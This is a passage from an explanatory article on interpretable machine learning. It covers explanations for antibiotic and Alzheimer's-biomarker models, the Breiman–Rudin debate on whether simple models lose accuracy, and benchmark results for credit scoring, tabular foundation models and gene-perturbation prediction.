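From the rationale, chemists could see which part of the molecule to keep while they varied the rest, which a score for a single compound cannot show. The rationale's effect on the success rate is harder to determine. Wong and Collins report that their approach substantially increased the share of real hits, but the approach also included the toxicity predictions and the chemical filters. Lynn Silver, an outside expert whom *Nature* consulted, thought the system might well improve the odds over random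 screening. The drugs are also far from ready for patients. Wong and Collins say that researchers still need to predict activity against several bacteria and under other conditions, such as in the presence of blood proteins.

### Short fragments of DNA in Alzheimer's disease

A more recent case involved a far larger network, Pleiades, which has 7 billion parameters. Prima Mente, an AI company that works on brain diseases, trained it on human DNA and methylation, a chemical marking that affects which genes are active. The company used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, says Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could test any in experiments.

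Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the two companies did this. The classifier was trained on data from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the classifier's internal activity into components, only a few of which are active at a time. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were closely correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, and Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most to the classifier.

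Goodfire then left the network aside and tested the idea with logistic regression. It computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which made 2,478 features. It repeated the selection on 100 bootstrap samples and kept the 11 features that appeared in at least 90 of them. It built similar models from other kinds of feature and tried them all on 25 people from a separate study:

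| Features in the simple model | AUC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types that the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Testing a simple model on new people was the right check, because the result does not depend on whether Goodfire interpreted the network correctly. But 25 people is a very small sample. The lower end of the interval for fragment length is barely above chance, and the interval overlaps widely with the one for methylation, so the data are not enough to establish that fragment length is the better signal. The 90% rule also does not control the false discovery rate.

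Goodfire also tested its final model on people with Parkinson's disease and got an AUC of 0.51. Goodfire says this may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but the model could also have failed because another laboratory collected or processed the blood differently.

Nobody has yet confirmed that fragment length reflects the disease. Goodfire acknowledges that it might only correlate with something else, such as how the samples were collected, and that experiments would be needed to find out. It says that tests on larger groups are under way. Elsewhere, Goodfire describes the result as the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose network like Pleiades, but for now it is a promising hypothesis with some support in data from 25 people.

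Other large biological models are producing candidates of the same kind. *FINGERS-7B* reports an AUC of 0.92 for detecting Alzheimer's before symptoms appear, and patterns in gut bacteria that predict mental decline three to five years ahead. The model is also meant to predict the effects of interventions. A high AUC is not evidence that it can, because the bacteria could simply reflect a change in diet.

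### When an experiment is enough

The discovery of the antibiotic halicin is the best argument for ignoring explanations. Stokes and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 molecules and applied it to more than 107 million, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*. They chose candidates by predicted score, chemical structure and availability. One was halicin, a known molecule that nobody had used as an antibiotic, and it worked in mice against two dangerous bacteria. They also found eight other antibacterial compounds. The researchers didn't need to know why the network had given these molecules high scores, because laboratory tests showed whether they stopped bacteria from growing.

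This argument does not apply to the Alzheimer's classifier. A chemist can obtain and test the molecule a prediction is about, but a biologist cannot design an experiment from the prediction that a patient has Alzheimer's until she knows which features it depends on. Research on genes and biomarkers therefore needs some explanation before the experiment, though a list of features is enough and nobody has to follow the network's whole calculation.

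The more a test costs, the more reliable the list must be. Suppose testing one gene in animals costs $50,000. If 20% of the candidates are false, finding ten real ones takes 12 or 13 tests on average and costs about $625,000. If 90% are false, it takes 100 tests and costs $5 million. If each test were instead a $5 growth test in a dish, those 100 tests would cost $500, and hardly anyone would pay for a better list. The antibiotic researchers could afford to test 39,312 compounds before they trained a model.

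A poor explanation can also waste money by leading biologists to study a signal that exists only in one hospital's samples. Knockoffs offer some protection because they provide an error rate when researchers know the distribution of the features well enough. Neither the search for rationales nor the sparse autoencoder provides one. The lack of an error rate mattered little for the antibiotics, since the team could test the compounds directly. It matters more for a blood signal, which needs hundreds of new patients to confirm and then further experiments to explain.

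Interpreting the network also did not reveal how the antibiotics work. Wong and Collins's team trained its networks only on whether compounds stopped bacteria or killed human cells, not on how they did so. The team had to study the two compounds further to learn that they disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterium's membrane.

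## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Lenders and biologists could avoid most of the trouble with post hoc explanations by using models that people can read. The usual objection is that such models predict less well. Breiman wrote in 2001 that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this is generally untrue. Both have evidence, and much of the dispute depends on how noisy the data are and which models count as simple.

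### Single trees against forests

Breiman valued readable models. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree he had built to find out what delayed criminal trials. One of its splits picked out a district with long delays, and as he left he heard a judge say he had known the people there were dragging their feet. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, and gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability.

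He compared the two on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on all of them, but by very different margins:

| What the model predicts | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Type of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |

A single decision tree would be a bad choice for reading letters, but a clinic that used one for diabetes would make about one more mistake per 100 patients than it would with a less interpretable model.

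Breiman also described the Rashomon effect, in which many different models have almost the same error. The name comes from a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same events. Suppose an analyst wants the best linear model with five features out of 30. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and many of them usually have an error within 1% of the lowest, but they differ in which features appear to matter. Breiman also found that removing a random 2 or 3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate.

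He used this to argue against statisticians who inferred the truth about nature from one well-fitting model. He did not consider that it might also undermine his own claim about simplicity.

### Rudin's argument from noise

If many models predict about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple, and an analyst can pick one of those with little loss of accuracy. Rudin made this point in 2019. She and her colleagues have since proposed that so many good models exist because of noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the features can't explain.

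In an invented example, two groups of borrowers differ only in an intricate combination of features, and their true default rates are 30% and 34%. With 500 borrowers from each group, the observed difference has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the data barely show that the groups differ. A complex model that treats the groups separately will often fit chance variation, and will then do worse on new borrowers. An analyst who sees this happen on test data moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models perform close to the best in that class.

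Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones. A curve with many slight bends, for example, usually lies close to a curve with fewer bends. So when a complex model predicts well, there is likely to be a simpler model close to it that predicts about as well.

This argument depends on noise. If one group always defaulted and the other never did, a handful of borrowers would reveal the pattern, and any model that ignored it would be clearly worse. Rudin therefore limits her claim to noisy problems. She accepts that enormously complex networks dominate in computer vision, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and in language. Breiman's table mostly fits this account, since letters have definite right answers and diabetes is hard to predict from a few measurements. Glass fits less well, because the forest was still much more accurate even though the error remained high.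 With only 214 samples, however, that error may be due more to a lack of data than to noise.

The argument also weakens as the data grow. With 50,000 borrowers in each group, which a large lender may have, the standard error shrinks to 0.3 points and the 4-point difference is clear. Noise also doesn't help if the simple models can't fit the true pattern. Additive models, for example, can't fit one in which the risky applicants are those with exactly one of two marks.

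Some of the best evidence for Rudin comes from Bruce Hoadley's reply to Breiman's paper. Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), found that every model with between 27 and 36 features performed equally well on test data. He tried to capture interactions by adjusting the scorecard for various groups of borrowers, but none of these adjustments improved it. The scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

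She had a similar experience when she predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes from repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could read the logistic regression, so they noticed problems in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions. A comparison of methods on a fixed data set leaves out this benefit.

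### Between a scorecard and a black box

Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity because the only simple models he considered were linear models and the trees grown by CART, his program from 1984. She counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper as simple, and some of these can do much more than a linear model.

A generalised additive model adds up one curve per feature. In a linear model, the risk that someone will reoffend has to change by the same amount with every year of age. A generalised additive model can let the risk fall and then level off, and anyone can see this on a plot. But no additive model can represent the 40-point rule.

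The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used additive model that builds its curves from small trees. It can also include terms for selected pairs of features. A person can read each of these terms as a small table, and one table reproduces the 40-point rule exactly. The model still leaves out combinations of three or more features, and the analyst has to keep the number of pairs small.

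Small decision trees have the opposite strengths. The 40-point rule takes two splits, one on card use and one on length of history. But suppose ten marks each add 10 points, whatever else is in the file. A scorecard needs ten weights for this, while a tree has to check all ten marks on every path and so needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end points. A tree small enough to read would ignore most of the marks for any one applicant.

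At each step, CART chooses the split that helps most at that point, and it never revises that choice. If the risky applicants are those with exactly one of two marks, neither mark helps as a first split, so CART may never find the combination. An optimised tree comes from a search over whole trees. This search was impossible on the computers of 1984 but now takes seconds or minutes, according to Rudin.

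Developers can also restrict boosted trees by limiting their depth. A tree that splits only once uses one feature, so the sum of thousands of such trees is an additive model. Trees with two levels of splits can represent the 40-point rule, but not a rule that depends on three features in combination. Each further level allows larger combinations and makes the model harder to plot.

A monotonic constraint forces a feature's effect to run in one direction. For example, a lender may require that predicted risk never fall as card use rises. The 40-point rule satisfies this constraint, but a constrained model can't capture an effect that changes direction. Suppose 6% of borrowers who barely use their cards default, compared with 4% of moderate users and 12% of heavy users. The model can't rate the first group as riskier than the second, so if those two groups are equally large, it will predict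 about 5% for both. The constraint makes reasons easier to state, but a constrained model with thousands of trees is still too large to read.

### The FICO home-loan challenge

In 2018 FICO held a public contest that tested the disagreement. The company released the records of about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes, and asked researchers to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments and explain the predictions. The organisers expected black-box models with explanations added afterwards. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead. It predicted 73.8% of outcomes correctly, compared with 73% for boosted trees.

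The team's model is additive in two layers. In the first, it sorts the features into groups, such as missed payments or card use, and a small model for each group turns its features into a risk between 0 and 1. In the second, it weights these risks, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. Here is an invented case with three groups:

| Group | Risk from the first layer | Weight | Contribution |
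|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Card use | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Length of history | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Starting value | | | −2.5 |
| Total | | | 0.3 |

A total log-odds of 0.3 means a 57% chance of falling behind. The applicant can see that missed payments contributed most, then check that group to see which ones.

The two layers also allow some interactions. Suppose one group contains both marks from the 40-point rule, its sum starts at −15, and each mark adds 10. With zero, one or two marks, the sum is −15, −5 or 5, which the logistic curve turns into a risk of about 0, 0.007 or 0.993, so the group's risk is high only when both marks are present. The model can't capture this interaction if its designers put the marks into separate groups, so its accuracy depends on how well they chose the groups.

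The contest result is best treated as a tie. On a test set of 2,000 people, an accuracy of about 73% has a standard error of one percentage point, which is more than the difference between the models. A tie is still enough for Rudin's argument, and she cites later experiments on FICO data that also support it. But the features were summaries prepared by credit experts, including an overall estimate of each applicant's risk. Simple models may do well on such data partly because people have already put the complicated patterns into the features. A lender that starts from raw transactions might find a larger gap in accuracy.

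### What a small gap costs a lender

Lenders often compare models by AUC, which is hard to translate into money. In tests by Blattner and colleagues, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.871 and logistic regression had 0.820. Suppose a lender uses models with these AUCs to rank 100,000 applicants, 10% of whom would default, and approves the 80,000 with the lowest predicted risk. If the scores of borrowers who repay and those who default follow bell curves of equal width, about 3,900 of the approved borrowers would default under logistic regression and about 2,950 under boosted trees. At a loss of $5,000 per default, boosted trees would save the lender almost $5 million.

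That overstates the cost of interpretability, since the boosted trees also had many more features. A well-built additive model might come much closer. But even if it reached 0.861, the lender would have about 200 more defaults than with the boosted trees, costing it about $1 million. So a gap that looks negligible can matter to a large lender, and many academic comparisons are too small to detect it.

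A less accurate model can also raise the amount of capital a bank must hold. Under the international formula for credit cards, required capital rises with the estimated chance of default, but less than proportionally. For a borrower with a 1% chance of default, the bank must hold 3.1% of the amount it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The requirement is 9.7% for a 5% chance and 14.0% for a 9% chance. A bank whose model rates every borrower at 5% must therefore hold 9.7%. If a more precise model rates half of them at 1% and half at 9%, the average requirement is about 8.5%, which is 12% less capital for the same borrowers. The saving is legitimate only if the more precise estimates are right.

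### Benchmarks on hundreds of data sets

Individual contests and examples can't show how common such gaps are. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real data sets, 137 with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They tuned each method for each data set and limited ordinary decision trees to six levels.

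For numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with additive neural networks and linear models with added powers and products of the features. Plain linear models were in the lowest group. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead, naive Bayes, an old method, did badly, and the rest were hard to tell apart. One reason for the similar results may be that a model can get the size of a risk wrong and still put a person on the right side of the cut-off, as the linear version of the 40-point rule does.

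Billa and colleagues also tested optimised trees, which Rudin had suggested. These were much smaller than ordinary trees but predicted slightly worse and took about 100 times as long to train. Better optimisation seems to improve the readability of trees more than their accuracy. The study included no black-box models, so it shows how much less accurate a linear model is than other interpretable models, but not how much less accurate interpretable models are than a black box.

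*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) includes both kinds. It scores models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a class or wrongly assigns others to it. Each class counts equally, however rare.

| Data set | Rows | Logistic regression | Single tree | Boosted trees (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit_g | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
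| Spambase | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Churn Modeling | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Car | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

Logistic regression is almost as accurate as boosted trees on the credit data, but far less accurate on Covertype, where the task is to identify the type of forest on a piece of land. A single tree closes about four-fifths of the gap between them on Covertype and more than nine-tenths on Car. Requiring a model to be linear can therefore reduce accuracy far more than requiring that a person can follow it. However, a tree fitted to half a million rows may be too large to read, and on Gesture even a single tree is far less accurate than boosted trees.

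Elhadri and colleagues introduced their own model, a neural network that makes its final prediction by adding up features described by short rules. It scored 0.700 on Credit_g and 0.878 on Covertype. They call it fully interpretable, which seems generous, because a single prediction on Covertype uses 115 of these features on average and the method finds no rule for some features.

### Interpretable foundation models for tables

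Boosted trees are no longer the most demanding standard for data in tables. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained beforehand on huge numbers of data sets, often artificial ones. An analyst gives the network her labelled cases together with a new one, and it predicts the new outcome without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared one of them, TabICLv2, with older methods in 386 tests from four collections of data sets. CatBoost is a program for boosted trees, and TICL³ is their own interpretable method. The table shows average accuracy:

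| Collection | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TICL³ | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

These results are good support for a moderate version of Rudin's claim. EBMs stay within two percentage points of boosted trees and are marginally ahead in one collection, while logistic regression is four to nine points behind. But EBMs trail the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points, and on 119 data sets with numerical outcomes their average error was 12% higher than CatBoost's. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 rows for training, which probably helps simple models, because complicated patterns take more data to learn.

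TICL³ recovers most of the foundation model's advantage by using it to build linear models. It first fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole data set. For each new case, it then uses the foundation model to find the most similar known cases, fits a second linear model to the first model's remaining errors on those cases, and adds the two models together. Each person thus gets her own set of weights, and the contributions of her features add up exactly to her score. But the weights don't show how her features affected the choice of similar cases, so a feature with a weight of zero may still have changed the prediction. A US lender that relied on the weights alone could therefore send a notice that omits a factor the system had used.

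*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) presents KernelICL, a model whose predictions can be explained by pointing to past cases. It predicts with a weighted average of known outcomes, giving more weight to cases that the network scores as more similar. If five similar borrowers count equally and two of them defaulted, the predicted risk is 40%. On 55 data sets, the best versions averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the original TabICL.

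Those versions spread their weight over too many cases for a person to check. Even a version that counts only the nearest cases needed about 12% of the training data on average, or 1,200 cases out of 10,000. When Miftachov and colleagues limited it to five cases, accuracy fell to 81.3%, so making the explanation short enough to inspect meant losing about two points. Eisenberg and colleagues found larger losses when they compared KernelICL with the newer TabICLv2. On CC-18, KernelICL scored 82.6% and TabICLv2 scored 87.2%. A doctor may find five similar patients helpful, but a refused loan applicant would learn little from five similar borrowers, because the network doesn't show what makes them similar to her.

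### Linear models and networks in biology

Several teams have trained neural networks to predict how thousands of genes in a cell respond when an experimenter raises or lowers the activity of one or two others. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven of these models, including five foundation models trained on data from many cells, in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

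In one data set, researchers raised the activity of 100 genes individually and of 124 pairs of genes. The networks were trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. They were compared with an additive rule that used no data on pairs. If raising gene A changes some other gene's activity by 2 units (on a logarithmic scale) and raising gene B changes it by 1, the rule predicts a change of 3 for both together. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this rule.

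The additive rule can't predict interactions, so the networks should have had an advantage there. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined 124,000 cases and found 5,035 in which a pair's effect differed clearly from the sum. No network was better at finding these than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were seldom right. The additive rule was more accurate on average because about 96% of the effects showed no clear interaction. Neither approach was much use for finding a pair of genes that matter only in combination, like the two marks in the 40-point rule.

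For single genes the models had not seen before, no network consistently beat a linear model, or even the average response to all the genes in the training data. The best predictions came from a linear model trained on similar experiments in another type of cell, so the right data helped more here than a more complex model. The test covered only four data sets, all from cancer cells, but *Systema* also found simple baselines comparable to three established methods on ten data sets.

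Later work has qualified the result without overturning it. In *Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects*, Zhu and Jerby (2025) argue that common measures of accuracy make trivial models look predictive, and report that their own machine-learning model consistently beats several leading ones. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on 25 data sets with 24 measures. One neural network, PerturbNet, was best at identifying which genes respond, but no method worked reliably across cell types. Foundation models still underestimated how strongly genes reinforce each other.

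Two papers from November 2026 illustrate how much a model's ranking depends on the measure. In *The Delta Gap*, a trivial linear baseline beats every deep model tested on one of the standard data sets. In *OCCAM*, a new deep model leads in five of 12 comparisons that include simple baselines. It tells the effects of different genes apart better than any of those baselines, scoring 0.644 against 0.569 in one type of cell. For the same cells, however, all five deep models tested had at least ten times the error of a "no change" baseline when predicting the level of gene activity. A biologist choosing which gene to test next may care more about telling effects apart, but one who needs the actual levels should use the baseline.

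Complex models have a clearer advantage in predicting yeast traits. Khaiwal, De Chiara and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting natural variation in the yeast phenotypic landscape with machine learning*, predicted traits such as growth and drug resistance from the genes of 1,011 strains. On 30 test traits, boosted trees gave the best prediction about 75% of the time, neural networks 16% and support vector machines 10%. Ridge regression, the only linear method in the comparison, was almost never the best. Laboratories can grow yeast under controlled conditions, which removes much of the noise that Rudin's argument depends on.

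Khaiwal and colleagues conclude that the relationship between genes and traits is mostly non-linear. A count of wins is weak evidence for this, because a method can win often by tiny margins. But before comparing the methods, they chose the features with the Lasso, a linear filter that can discard genes that matter only in combination, so the test may have understated what non-linear models can do. The boosted trees also gave high importance to damage in SPO12, a gene that affects how yeast forms spores. Earlier work had linked the gene to this trait, but the damage is too rare for a standard test of one variant at a time to detect, so a geneticist who used only that simpler method would have missed this finding and lost some accuracy.
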